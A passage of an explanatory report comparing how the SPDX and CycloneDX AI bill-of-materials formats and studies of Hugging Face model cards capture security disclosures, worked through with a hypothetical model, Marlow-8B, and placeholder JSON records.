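- "securityThreatModel", for a document on the threats the product faces.
- "certificationReport", for a report from an accredited or independent body.
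- "secureSoftwareAttestation", for assurances about secure development practices.
- "securityPolicy", for instructions on reporting new vulnerabilities.

With these labels, the bank could automatically find every product from its 40 suppliers that has a penetration-test report, and it could tell a certificate from an independent body apart from a standard that the supplier merely lists. Someone would still have to read the reports, because the label shows only what kind of document to expect. The specification makes both the label and the address optional within a link, so a supplier could add a link with no address.

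Suppliers can use the Extension profile to define their own fields for anything SPDX doesn't cover. Marlow could create a "security control" extension with fields for a control's name, where it runs and which test supports it, and attach one to the model for each control. The specification presents extensions partly as a way to develop fields that could later become standard. Until then, they work between parties that understand them. If each of the bank's 40 suppliers invented a different extension, the bank's software would have to support 40 formats, which is hardly better than receiving the information as plain text.

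Another option is an annotation, which is a statement about an element. Each annotation has its own creation record, which helps show who made a claim. The laboratory that trained the base model could be the named author of an annotation about adversarial training, and the firm that fine-tuned the model could add its own annotation to record whether it had repeated the tests. The contents would still be free text.

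### Marlow-8B in SPDX

The fragment below has two elements from a possible SPDX 3.0.1 file. The rest of the file would contain the creation details, the licence relationships, records for the supplier, library and vulnerability, and the line that identifies the SPDX vocabulary. The "urn" addresses, the version and the date are placeholders.

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:marlow-8b",
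  "creationInfo": "_:created",
  "name": "Marlow-8B",
  "suppliedBy": "urn:example:marlow",
  "releaseTime": "2026-11-02T00:00:00Z",
  "software_packageVersion": "1.0",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
  "software_downloadLocation": "urn:example:marlow-8b-weights",
  "verifiedUsing": [{
    "type": "Hash",
    "algorithm": "sha256",
    "hashValue": "4b1f0c7e9a3d52868e17c0f4d29b6a530f8e41c7b2a95d3660e7184fc3ad925b"
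  }],
  "externalRef": [{
    "type": "ExternalRef",
    "externalRefType": "securityOther",
    "locator": ["urn:example:marlow-8b-signature"],
    "comment": "Signature for the weights"
  }],
  "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Included adversarial training.",
  "ai_limitation": "The prompt-injection filter runs only in the hosted service.",
  "ai_metric": [{
    "type": "DictionaryEntry",
    "key": "successful prompt-injection attempts",
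    "value": "30 of 500"
  }],
  "comment": "Marlow stores its own weights encrypted, with access by role."
},
{
  "type": "security_VexAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:vex-1",
  "creationInfo": "_:created",
  "from": "urn:example:loader-vulnerability",
  "relationshipType": "affects",
  "to": ["urn:example:loading-library"],
  "security_actionStatement": "No patch is available yet."
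}
```

The second element is a VEX statement that the vulnerability affects the loading library. The fragment contains all six facts, but some fit the format much better than others.

| | Fact | Where it goes | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SHA-256 hash | verifiedUsing | Defined field |
| 1 | Signature on the weights | A link labelled "securityOther" | No label for signatures, so Marlow uses the catch-all |
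| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | comment | No place of its own |
| 3 | Adversarial training | informationAboutTraining | Free text about training in general |
| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | limitation | Free text, and only as a warning |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | metric | Defined field, but Marlow chooses the name and the wording |
| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | Security profile | Defined fields |

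Only the test result and the facts that ordinary software also has fit well. All three controls end up in free text. Another supplier might describe its filter in a comment or under "informationAboutApplication", which covers how software uses the model. A search of the bank's 40 files for "prompt-injection filter" would be as unreliable as under the G7 list. It would also return Marlow-8B, whose entry uses those words only in a warning that the filter isn't supplied with the weights.

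Marlow could delete everything in the first element from "verifiedUsing" onwards, and the whole second element. The rest would still contain everything SPDX requires of an AI package.

### Reasons for optional fields

The maintainers say they required so little because they put adoption ahead of completeness. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the working group required only information that most real projects were likely to have and that would meet the needs of regulators or auditors, and it left more ambitious fields for later releases. The specification similarly describes the Core profile's required fields as "rather minimal to allow maximum flexibility".

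One good reason not to make attack tests mandatory is that many people who write SPDX records will be describing somebody else's model. A large software company that tried out the AI profile could fill in 40% of the fields for third-party models using web scraping and outside databases. If test results were mandatory, the company couldn't write a valid record for any model whose supplier hadn't published test results.

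But that reason doesn't explain why there is no field for controls, since suppliers can leave out an optional field and the AI profile already has 15 of them. The working group's criteria may explain more. A field had to be relevant, its information had to be representable, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. A security control might not meet the second criterion as easily as a hash does, because suppliers have no shared vocabulary for describing controls. This is only a guess, as Rajbahadur and colleagues don't discuss controls specifically. They refer readers to the Linux Foundation's guide to implementing an AIBOM with SPDX 3 for the fields that the group took from model cards and similar documents, the fields it rejected, and its reasons.

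There may also have been little demand for security fields. Between 2022 and mid-2023, the researchers interviewed ten practitioners about what an AIBOM should contain, without showing them the proposed fields. The answers covered data, models, code, the computing environment, processes and governance, with no category for security. One lead data scientist wanted to know about the licence, support, training data, biases, accuracy and test methods. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks. Most companies also had little experience defending language-model products at the time, so similar interviews today might well produce a different list.

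The group postponed two subjects that the practitioners raised, configuration and deployment, because the information was hard to capture. Whether Marlow's filter is running is this kind of information. Bennet's slides on 3.1 include a new Service profile and list "security posture" as something to record about cloud services. If the final version allows a separate record for Marlow's hosted service, Marlow could attach the filter to that record, making clear that it is not part of the download.

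Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX could represent everything that the medical-device rules they studied call for, but partly because those rules accept general summaries and descriptions. They also warn that relying on such free text may limit traceability and automation. This concern applies to Marlow's three controls as well.

The proposed Threat and Controls profile could fix this. Bennet's roadmap connects it to two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit: ATT&CK, which lists attackers' techniques, and D3FEND, which lists defences. These could supply the shared vocabulary that the G7 list lacks. But both catalogues grew out of the defence of ordinary computer networks, and the roadmap doesn't mention ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It isn't clear how well the new profile would describe adversarial training. If it works like the other profiles, suppliers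 will also be free to ignore it, since only Core is mandatory.

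## CycloneDX and its machine-learning records

CycloneDX, the other main format, lets a supplier link a claim about a security control to the thing it protects, to a requirement and to evidence. The G7 list and SPDX's AI profile have no equivalent. However, these links are separate from the part of CycloneDX designed for AI models, and suppliers don't have to use them. A valid record of a model needs only four pieces of information, none of them about security.

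### An OWASP project and an Ecma standard

CycloneDX began in 2017 in the community around OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation. According to Ecma International's *Overview*, it now covers software, hardware, services, machine learning models and more. Suppliers can write CycloneDX files in JSON, XML or Protocol Buffers, and the JSON schema is the reference version.

According to OWASP, CycloneDX first supported AI models in version 1.5, released in June 2023, ten months before SPDX 3.0. Version 1.6 followed in April 2024, and Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved it as the standard ECMA-424 on 26 June 2024 (OWASP, *CycloneDX v1.6 Now an Ecma International Standard*). Version 1.7 came out in October 2025, and Ecma International made it the standard's second edition that December (*CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025). CycloneDX's online reference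 still listed 1.7 as the latest version in November 2026.

Version 1.7 seems to have changed little for models. OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released* describes additions for cryptography, patents, citations and control over distribution, but no change to model records. Two of these could still help with security disclosure:

- A citation shows who supplied a particular piece of information. In the AIBOM for the bank's help-desk product, the vendor could attribute a statement about adversarial training to the laboratory that trained the base model.
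- A sharing label shows how widely recipients may pass the information on. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol and run from "CLEAR" (no restrictions) to "RED" (named recipients only). A supplier could mark a record with detailed test results "AMBER", which limits it to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. The label is only an instruction, and nothing in the file enforces it.

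### Four required values

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* lists 18 fields at the top level of a file and requires two, the format's name and version. The file doesn't have to list any components, but each one it lists needs a type and a name. Marlow could therefore describe its model in a valid file with only the values "CycloneDX", "1.7", "machine-learning-model" and "Marlow-8B". SPDX requires more, including the supplier, release time and download location.

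The small number of required fields fits the project's design principles, which include making the format easy to adopt and avoiding anything that stops people from identifying risks.

### The model card

CycloneDX puts most of the information specific to AI in an object called "modelCard", which has three main parts.

| Part | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| modelParameters | How the model learned, its task, architecture and datasets, and the formats of its inputs and outputs |
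| quantitativeAnalysis | Performance metrics and graphics |
| considerations | Intended users and uses, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, ethical considerations, fairness assessments and environmental impact |

None of these fields is for security controls or known attacks, probably because of the object's origins. According to a comment in the schema, reproduced in the documentation for the software library SBoM, the object is based on TensorFlow's Model Card Toolkit, with portions from another toolkit, VerifyML. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains that the TensorFlow toolkit was one of the few frameworks available at the time. Such toolkits help developers produce model cards like those that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, whose template also lacks a security section. OWASP adds that AI has changed quickly since then and that it plans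 significant improvements.

Some fields can still hold security information. A performance metric has fields for its type, its value, a confidence interval and the "slice" of data it covers. Marlow could enter the 6% success rate for injection attempts with an interval of 4% to 8%. Neither the G7 list nor SPDX has a dedicated place for the interval. Marlow could also use "slice" to note whether the filter was running, although the field is meant for subsets of the data, such as one language.

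CycloneDX's own example, for a text-to-speech model, includes a security control in an unexpected place, the "ethicalConsiderations" field. The field lists the risk that somebody uses the model to impersonate people, with the mitigation "Limit access to trained models and implement watermarking in outputs." Limiting access is a security control, but the wording could mean either that the supplier already does this or that it advises customers to do it.

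The same example recommends adversarial training in its fairness section to counteract biases in the data. A buyer who searched the bank's 40 records for "adversarial training" would find this model, although the entry has nothing to do with resisting attacks.

### What "SHOULD" means

According to its description in the schema, the model card object "SHOULD be specified" for any machine learning model and must not be specified for other kinds of component.

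In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, while "must" or "shall" marks a requirement. In capitals, "should" usually has the meaning defined in the internet document RFC 2119, which allows departures from the recommendation for good reasons, but only after considering the consequences. CycloneDX does not require a supplier to explain its reasons. A supplier that leaves out the model card goes against the recommendation but still has a valid file, so the card is optional under the definition used here. A file with an empty model card is also valid.

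The JSON schema does not enforce the "must not". It has no rule that connects the model card to the component's type, so a validator (a program that checks files against the schema) would accept a model card attached to an ordinary software library.

### Security information outside the card

Most of the useful places for security information are in parts of CycloneDX that also serve ordinary software.

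A component can have any number of hashes, each with a value and one of 14 named algorithms. For a model stored as several files, OWASP recommends listing each file as a component under the model. Its example, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-7B, has weights in eight files. The supplier can then mark the list "complete" to tell readers that no files are missing.

Suppliers can also state whether their list of vulnerabilities is complete, so an empty list can be less ambiguous than a blank G7 element. CycloneDX has no equivalent statement for security controls.

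A component can carry a digital signature, which covers its entry in the record but not the weights. If another firm assembles the AIBOM, it could copy Marlow's signed entry unchanged, and the bank could use Marlow's public key to verify that nobody had altered the hash in it.

The vulnerability list can hold severity ratings, recommendations and affected versions. As in SPDX, suppliers can also include VEX statements and weaknesses that have no public identifier.

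For outside documents, the schema has labelled links that include:

- "threat-model", for an analysis of threats, weaknesses and countermeasures.
- "adversary-model", for assumptions about an attacker's goals and abilities.
- "risk-assessment", for an analysis of what could go wrong.
- "pentest-report", for the results of a penetration test.
- "certification-report", for a certificate from a certification body.
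- "digital-signature", which Marlow could use for the signature on its weights.
- "rfc-9116", for a security.txt contact file. CycloneDX's *Releases* page lists this as an addition in version 1.6.

An adversary model would be particularly useful next to the results of an attack test, because it could describe the kind of attacker the testers imitated. Unlike SPDX, CycloneDX requires both a label and an address for every link.

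Anything else can go in "properties", a list of names and values that the supplier chooses. If Marlow added a field called "securityControls" to the model's entry, a validator would reject the file, because the schema doesn't permit unknown fields there. But it would accept a property called "marlow:input-filter". Organisations can register their names in a public list, though they don't have to, and CycloneDX's registered names for AI cover details such as the number of parameters and the tuning method.

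Any program that reads CycloneDX can display a property, whereas an SPDX extension may need special software. But suppliers can still use different names for the same defence, as they can under the G7 list.

### A declaration, step by step

Declarations are CycloneDX's most detailed way to report a security control. OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.6 Released* introduced them in 2024 as CycloneDX Attestations. They were designed to show that a product or organisation meets a standard, and they aren't specific to AI.

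Suppose the bank is considering Marlow's hosted service. It writes its security requirements in CycloneDX format, which the standard allows any organisation to do, and sends them to Marlow. A declaration about the prompt-injection filter would then work like this:

1. The bank's file defines a requirement with the identifier "AI-7" and the text "The supplier screens user input for prompt injection." Marlow copies this definition into its own record.
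2. Marlow chooses the target, meaning the thing that the claim is about. Here it is the hosted service and not the model.
3. Marlow writes the claim: "A filter screens all user input for prompt injection." It can add its reasoning for why the evidence supports this.
4. Marlow attaches or links to the evidence, which is the report on the 500 injection attempts. The evidence entry has fields for its author, its reviewer, when it was created and when it expires.
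5. The record identifies an assessor, who judges the claim. A field called "thirdParty" shows whether the assessor is outside the organisation that made the claim. Marlow assesses itself, so the value is false.
6. The assessor writes an attestation that connects AI-7 to the claim. It can include a score from 0 to 1 for how well the claim meets the requirement and another for how confident the assessor is, each with a written rationale.
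7. The assessor signs the attestation. A named person at Marlow can also affirm all of the declarations together.

This solves several problems with the earlier formats. The target shows that the filter protects the hosted service, so a firm that downloads the weights has less reason to think the filter comes with them. The "thirdParty" field distinguishes an outside assessment from a supplier's own opinion. The evidence has an expiry date, which matters because new attacks can make an old test misleading.

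The requirement also makes searching much more reliable. If all 40 of the bank's suppliers link their claims to AI-7, the bank's software can collect the claims even if one supplier calls its defence a filter and another calls it a guardrail. This only works if everyone uses the same set of requirements, and a supplier with 50 customers wouldn't want to answer 50 different sets. Published standards could reduce the work, and Ecma names four from OWASP that are available in CycloneDX format: ASVS, MASVS, SCVS and SAMM. These cover general software security, so they are unlikely to standardise the terms for AI-specific defences.

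The schema defines a conformance score of 1 as full conformance but gives no method for calculating lower scores, so scores from different assessors are not comparable unless the assessors agree on a method. Marlow might enter 0.94 because 94% of the injection attempts failed. But AI-7 only requires the supplier to screen the input, which Marlow does, so a score of 1 would be fairer. If the bank had instead required that 99% of attempts fail, Marlow would not meet the requirement, and a score of 0.94 would make that failure look like a near pass.

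The 500 attempts may also be weak evidence for this claim. Even if the filter was on, the model might have resisted most of the attacks without it, so the result alone wouldn't show how much the filter helped. Running the same attacks with the filter on and off would measure its effect.

The schema has places for contrary information. An independent tester's finding could appear as a counter-claim, and the 30 successful attacks as counter-evidence. But if Marlow writes the file, Marlow decides whether to include them. Apart from some rules for signatories, the schema requires almost nothing inside a declaration. A claim with no evidence is valid, as is an attestation with no assessor, score or signature.

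### Marlow-8B in CycloneDX

The file below contains all six facts about the example model. It records the three controls as claims but leaves out the requirement, the evidence and the attestation. The "urn" address, the version numbers and the identifiers are placeholders.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
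      "bom-ref": "marlow-8b",
      "name": "Marlow-8B",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "4b1f0c7e9a3d52868e17c0f4d29b6a530f8e41c7b2a95d3660e7184fc3ad925b"
      }],
      "externalReferences": [{
        "type": "digital-signature",
        "url": "urn:example:marlow-8b-signature"
      }],
      "modelCard": {
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
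          "performanceMetrics": [{
            "type": "successful prompt-injection attempts",
            "value": "30 of 500",
            "confidenceInterval": {
              "lowerBound": "4%",
              "upperBound": "8%"
            }
          }]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "loading-library",
    "name": "example-loader",
    "version": "2.3"
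  }],
  "services": [{
    "bom-ref": "marlow-hosted",
    "name": "Marlow-8B hosted service"
  }],
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "id": "EXAMPLE-1",
    "description": "No patch is available yet.",
    "affects": [{ "ref": "loading-library" }]
  }],
  "declarations": {
    "targets": {
      "organizations": [{ "bom-ref": "marlow", "name": "Marlow" }]
    },
    "claims": [
      {
        "target": "marlow",
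        "predicate": "Marlow encrypts its stored weights and limits access by role."
      },
      {
        "target": "marlow-8b",
        "predicate": "The model had adversarial training."
      },
      {
        "target": "marlow-hosted",
        "predicate": "A filter screens user input for prompt injection."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

One of the three controls applies to the company, one to the model and one to the hosted service. A downstream firm could infer from this that only the adversarial training comes with the weights.

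| | Fact | Where it goes | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SHA-256 hash | hashes | Defined field |
| 1 | Signature on the weights | A link labelled "digital-signature" | Has its own label, unlike in SPDX |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | A claim about the company | Clear target, free-text description |
| 3 | Adversarial training | A claim about the model | Clear target, free-text description |
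| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | A claim about the hosted service | Clear target, free-text description |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | performanceMetrics | Defined fields, but Marlow chooses the wording |
| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | vulnerabilities | Defined fields |

The file still does not show whether the filter was running during the injection test. Marlow could record this in the metric's "slice" field or in an evidence entry.

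A supplier that relied on the model card alone would produce a much weaker record, because it could mention the missing filter under "technicalLimitations" but would have no obvious place to report encrypted storage. OWASP's guide covers the model card in detail, but its table of contents has no section on security controls or declarations, so a supplier who follows the guide could easily overlook the best place to report a defence.

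### What a program can check

The bank can use a validator to check whether a record is properly formed, meaning that it has the required fields, correct field names and values of the right type. These checks catch ordinary mistakes, including some in OWASP's guide. A validator would reject one of the guide's shortened examples because it gives the manufacturer as plain text where the schema needs an object, and another because it uses the field name "composition" instead of "compositions".

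But a valid file can contain obvious errors. The schema applies the same pattern to every hash, so a validator would accept a 32-character value labelled SHA-256, although a real SHA-256 value has 64 characters in hexadecimal. The JSON schema also requires only non-empty text where a claim refers to its evidence, so Marlow could refer to an evidence entry that doesn't exist and the file would pass.

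The bank could catch many of these errors with its own software, but other questions would need a person.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Is the file valid? | A validator |
| Do the weights match the hash? | A program with access to the weights |
| Has anybody altered a signed entry? | A program with the signer's public key |
| Does every link inside the file lead somewhere? | A short extra program |
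| Has the evidence expired? | A program, if the supplier entered an expiry date |
| Does a listed library have a known vulnerability? | A scanner |
| Did the testers use realistic attacks? | A person who reads the test report |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | A person who understands both |
| Is the filter running today? | Someone with access to the hosted service |

For Marlow's file, software could check the hash, the signature on the weights and the library, but for the three controls it could only confirm that Marlow has made a claim and show what the claim is about.

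### Plans for version 2.0

OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announced a much larger version for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Suppliers will be able to publish a threat model, a risk register or an inventory of controls as a separate document. Marlow could then update its list of defences when the filter changed, without reissuing the model's record.

The new version is also meant to make claims easier to judge. OWASP says each finding will list the technique and tool used, the confidence level, the location of the evidence, the time and the party responsible. A supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's could appear side by side even if they disagree. For AI agents, a record could describe which tools the agent may call and where it needs human approval. This is close to the information on autonomy that the G7 agencies left out.

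The announcement doesn't specify whether the inventory of controls will use standard names. Without them, the bank would still struggle to compare defences across its 40 suppliers. OWASP also promises that the smallest version 2.0 document will be no bigger than today's smallest, so Marlow will probably still be able to send the bank a valid record with no security information.

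## What 97,940 Hugging Face models disclose

SPDX and CycloneDX both give suppliers a place to report at least part of a model's security. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AIBOM for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face to see what suppliers publish. About one AIBOM in six has an entry on technical limitations, and about one in ten has one on safety risks. The study can't show how many suppliers report a security control, because the tool used to generate the AIBOMs has no field for one.

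### From model page to record

Erfan and colleagues collected 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 3.3% with more than 100 downloads. This cut-off excluded models that hardly anyone uses and kept the number of automated requests to Hugging Face manageable. The sample includes 82,591 text-generation models (84%) but only 1,082 image classifiers, so the averages mostly describe language models.

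The OWASP AIBOM Generator produced the records. A user enters the name of a Hugging Face model, and the tool collects what it can from the model card, the site's metadata and the model's configuration files, then writes a CycloneDX file. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the developers introduced the tool at the RSAC security conference in 2025 and later contributed it to OWASP.

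No supplier took part in the study, so the records show only what an outsider can collect automatically from a public page. A supplier like Marlow might tell a paying customer much more. Few people seem to generate AIBOMs this way outside research. The counter on the tool's website, which OWASP runs, stood at 3,085.

### The completeness score

The tool gives each record a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, each worth a fixed number of points (its weight), and awards points for the share of fields it managed to fill:

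> category points = weight × (fields present ÷ fields in the category)
>
> final score = sum of category points × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 if nothing important is missing. A record loses 10% if it lacks two or three of the fields the tool classes as critical, and 20% if it lacks four or more. A record that lacks five or more "important" fields loses 5%, in addition to any penalty for missing critical fields.

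The averages across all 97,940 records work out like this:

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

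Erfan and colleagues report a lower mean score, 54.31. The 5% penalty accounts for almost all of the difference, since 57.0 × 0.95 is about 54.2. So most records were probably missing at least five important fields.

Much of the mean score of 54 has little to do with suppliers' documentation, so the score doesn't show that suppliers document about half of what they should. Twenty points are for the four required fields, which are the format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the record's own version. The tool fills these in whenever it writes a proper CycloneDX file. It can also take the model's name, supplier and web address from Hugging Face.

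The lowest score in the sample was 46.6. A record gets this score if it has the lowest observed value in every category, for a total of 49.1 points, and then loses 5% of that total. The average score was less than eight points higher.

### What the records contained

| Information | Share of records |
| --- | --- |
| The four required fields | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.70% |
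| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Compliance with standards | 0% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Metrics | 0% |

Almost every record (99.99%) has a description field, and the tool's score counts it as present. But when Erfan and colleagues checked for placeholder text, they found only 211 records with a meaningful description. They warn users not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete.

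### No points for security controls

The study has no field for security controls, file hashes, signatures or known vulnerabilities. The "metric" field could hold the result of an attack test, but it was empty in every record.

The "safetyRiskAssessment" field shares its name with the SPDX field for product safety, so it probably doesn't cover security. The "standardCompliance" field could have held a security certificate, but it was empty in every record.

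The tool writes CycloneDX 1.6, the version that introduced declarations, so a future release of the tool could record a claim about a filter and what the filter protects without changing file formats. Someone would first have to decide which security fields the tool should look for.

If Marlow put all six facts about Marlow-8B under the heading "Security" on its Hugging Face page, the model's score would probably stay the same. If it moved the warning about the missing filter to a section on limitations, the tool might count that as a technical limitation. Declaring a licence seems to add 2.8 points before penalties, because the average score in the basic-information category is almost exactly what it would be if models differed only in whether they declared a licence.

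This limits what a buyer can do with the score. According to OWASP, the score evaluates how well a model is documented, and it supports transparency, security and compliance. If the bank ranked its 40 suppliers by this score, a supplier with a licence and a list of datasets could easily rank above one that had published a careful prompt-injection test. A supplier who wanted a better score would also have no reason to add security information.

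### When 0% is the tool's fault

Some of the zeros can't accurately reflect what suppliers publish. The best evidence comes from an earlier and much smaller study. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) built their own AIBOM generator and tested it on 312 Hugging Face models, drawn at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes.

ALOHA looks for 12 fields, none of them about security, and it filled 60.74% of them across the sample. D'Avino and colleagues then read the model cards to see why the rest were empty. For 77.62% of the gaps, the information was not in the card. For another 21.56%, the supplier had put it in a section where the tool didn't look for it. In the remaining cases, readers had to accept conditions before they could open the card.

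Adding the misplaced information back in gives a rough idea of how much a tool can miss:

| Information | OWASP tool, 97,940 models | ALOHA, 312 models | Same 312 models, after manual reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | 0.22% (meaningful only) | 43% | 82% |
| Performance metrics | 0% | 13% | 46% |
| Intended uses | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% | 38% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the ALOHA models were more popular and the studies took place more than a year apart. But the differences in sample can't explain the whole gap. If ALOHA could find descriptions for 43% of all 1,643 eligible models, that would be about 700 descriptions. The later study found only 211 meaningful descriptions in a sample about 60 times larger, which probably included most of the same models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found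 evaluation metrics in more than 90%, which is further evidence that the zero for metrics is wrong.

The row for performance metrics matters most for security, because a supplier might well report an attack test there. ALOHA missed the metrics in 101 of the 142 cards that had them somewhere. A tool that searched for attack results the same way might miss most of them.

Some of the OWASP tool's zeros may be due to how it extracts information. *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Li, 2025) describes the tool before it moved to OWASP. That version copied some fields from structured data, which is fairly reliable, but filled others, including "informationAboutTraining" and "safetyRiskAssessment", by searching the model card's text for patterns. If a supplier's wording didn't match the pattern, the field stayed empty.

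The instructions for OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* list two optional settings, one that uses AI to improve the metadata and one that summarises descriptions. Erfan and colleagues don't mention turning on either, so the tool might have produced more meaningful descriptions with different settings.

Pattern matching can also produce false positives. A search for phrases about safety risks could match a sentence saying that nobody had assessed them. The 9.76% for safety-risk assessments is therefore best read as the share of records in which the tool found text that looked relevant, not the share of models whose suppliers had assessed the risks.

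Erfan and colleagues checked 100 records by hand, comparing the scores in their dataset with the tool's reports to make sure their software had copied the results correctly. They didn't compare the records with the original model pages, so the check couldn't reveal information that the tool had missed. They acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may affect which fields appear.

Better extraction would help less with security information than with other subjects, because suppliers have no agreed place to put it. D'Avino and colleagues list 35 headings from Hugging Face's model card template, along with the common alternatives they found, and none is about security. A tool would have to search the whole card and then determine whether, for example, "filter" meant a defence against prompt injection or a step in cleaning the training data.

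### Which repositories have more documentation

Models with a licence, a list of datasets and a link to a paper usually have more of the other information as well. Erfan and colleagues compared eight combinations of these three signals, including the following:

| What the repository has | Models | Technical limitations | Safety-risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence, datasets and paper | 6,373 | 37.02% | 28.57% |
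| Datasets and paper, but no licence | 2,216 | 83.62% | 6.68% |
| None of the three | 18,667 | 2.87% | 1.33% |

A model in the first group was about 21 times as likely as one in the last group to have a safety-risk entry. Suppliers who take documentation seriously probably do several things at once, such as adding a paper and writing about risks, so this difference doesn't mean that adding a paper would make a supplier write about risks.

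Oddly, the middle group has by far the highest share of entries on limitations but few on safety risks. Perhaps many of these cards came from the same publisher or template, but Erfan and colleagues don't explain the result. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat any one of these signals as a measure of overall quality.

The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, and the tool rates even these as only moderately complete. Many are compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma that other people have uploaded in a format for ordinary computers. They can reuse the original model card, which helps the score, but any attack test in the card would apply to the original weights, and compression might have changed how well the model resists attack.

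Chae and colleagues found that, among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards had a higher density of safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few. The bank therefore couldn't assume that a base model with millions of downloads came with better security information than an obscure one.

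Many cards are also too short to cover much. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67.04% of Hugging Face models had a model card and that the median card was about 238 words. Marlow's longer entry for the G7 "security controls" element would take up about a fifth of a card that length.

### Direct evidence on security information

Neither AIBOM tool looks for security controls, so studies that examined suppliers' documents directly are more relevant. None of these studies gives a reliable figure for how often suppliers disclose controls.

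The highest figure comes from Chae and colleagues, whose keyword count works out to 58% of their 500 models. But their "information security" keywords include "capabilities" and "availability", so a card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count even if it contained nothing about security. The true share is almost certainly lower, though the count doesn't show by how much.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looked more closely at ten popular model families and found much less disclosure. The most commonly reported safeguard was data curation, which means selecting or filtering the training data. Six of the ten families documented it, sometimes in only one to three sentences. Only gpt-oss reported tampering tests. These families come from major developers with more resources than most suppliers on Hugging Face, so the average supplier is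 unlikely to disclose more.

*Model Cards Revisited* similarly found that cards rarely explain security measures, but this finding rests partly on a sample of ten cards. Five came from a group that earlier studies had praised and five from a list of trending models, so the selection should, if anything, have favoured good documentation.

One of the 30 model indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) specifically covers whether the developer discloses its security measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights. Marlow could get credit for disclosing its encrypted storage and role-based access, whereas the OWASP tool has no field for either. As with the G7 element, though, a developer that described weak protection would still meet the indicator.

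Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with more specific questions about attacks. It has checkboxes for whether a model resists prompts that try to override its instructions, and spaces for the test set, the success rate and the most effective type of attack. Marlow's "30 of 500" would fit there, and a tool could find it without searching the rest of the card. However, suppliers could leave these spaces blank too.

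Suppliers seem to publish contact details for reporting vulnerabilities more often than information about defences. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 64% of 264 AI vendors had some public way to report or disclose a vulnerability. About 40% ran a bug bounty programme, which pays people for valid reports. These figures cover companies, not individual models, so they can't be compared directly with the Hugging Face results.

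Having a contact doesn't always help someone who has found a weakness in a model. Only 18% of the vendors' policies explicitly mentioned AI issues, while 24% focused on traditional vulnerabilities. A researcher would usually know what to do about a flaw in a vendor's website, but might not know whether the vendor wanted to hear about a new prompt-injection attack. Marlow lists no contact, so a researcher who got past the filter would first have to find someone to tell.

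## Records backed by tests and signatures

A buyer cannot check a claim in a supplier's AIBOM that a model had adversarial training, because the training leaves nothing recognisable in the weights. Several research systems attach evidence to such records. They are fairly good at showing who made a claim or how a file was produced, but they do much less to show that a defence works. None of the four systems described below reports a test of a defence against prompt injection.

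### Three kinds of proof

Evidence for the claim about Marlow-8B's adversarial training could show three different things.

| Kind of proof | What it would show | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who said it | Marlow made this claim, and nobody has changed it since | Marlow could be mistaken or lying |
| A step took place | A run of adversarial training produced these weights | The training might have had little effect |
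| A control works | The model resists more attacks than it did before the training | Attackers might use methods the testers didn't try |

The Coalition for Secure AI divides claims by their content instead. Integrity claims tie a model to a hash, provenance claims describe how it was made, and property claims cover anything else, such as a benchmark score. All of them include the words "as attested by identity A". So if Marlow signed the property claim "30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded", the signature would prove only that Marlow made the claim. The customer has to decide whether to trust Marlow, and can stop if the claim turns out to be false.

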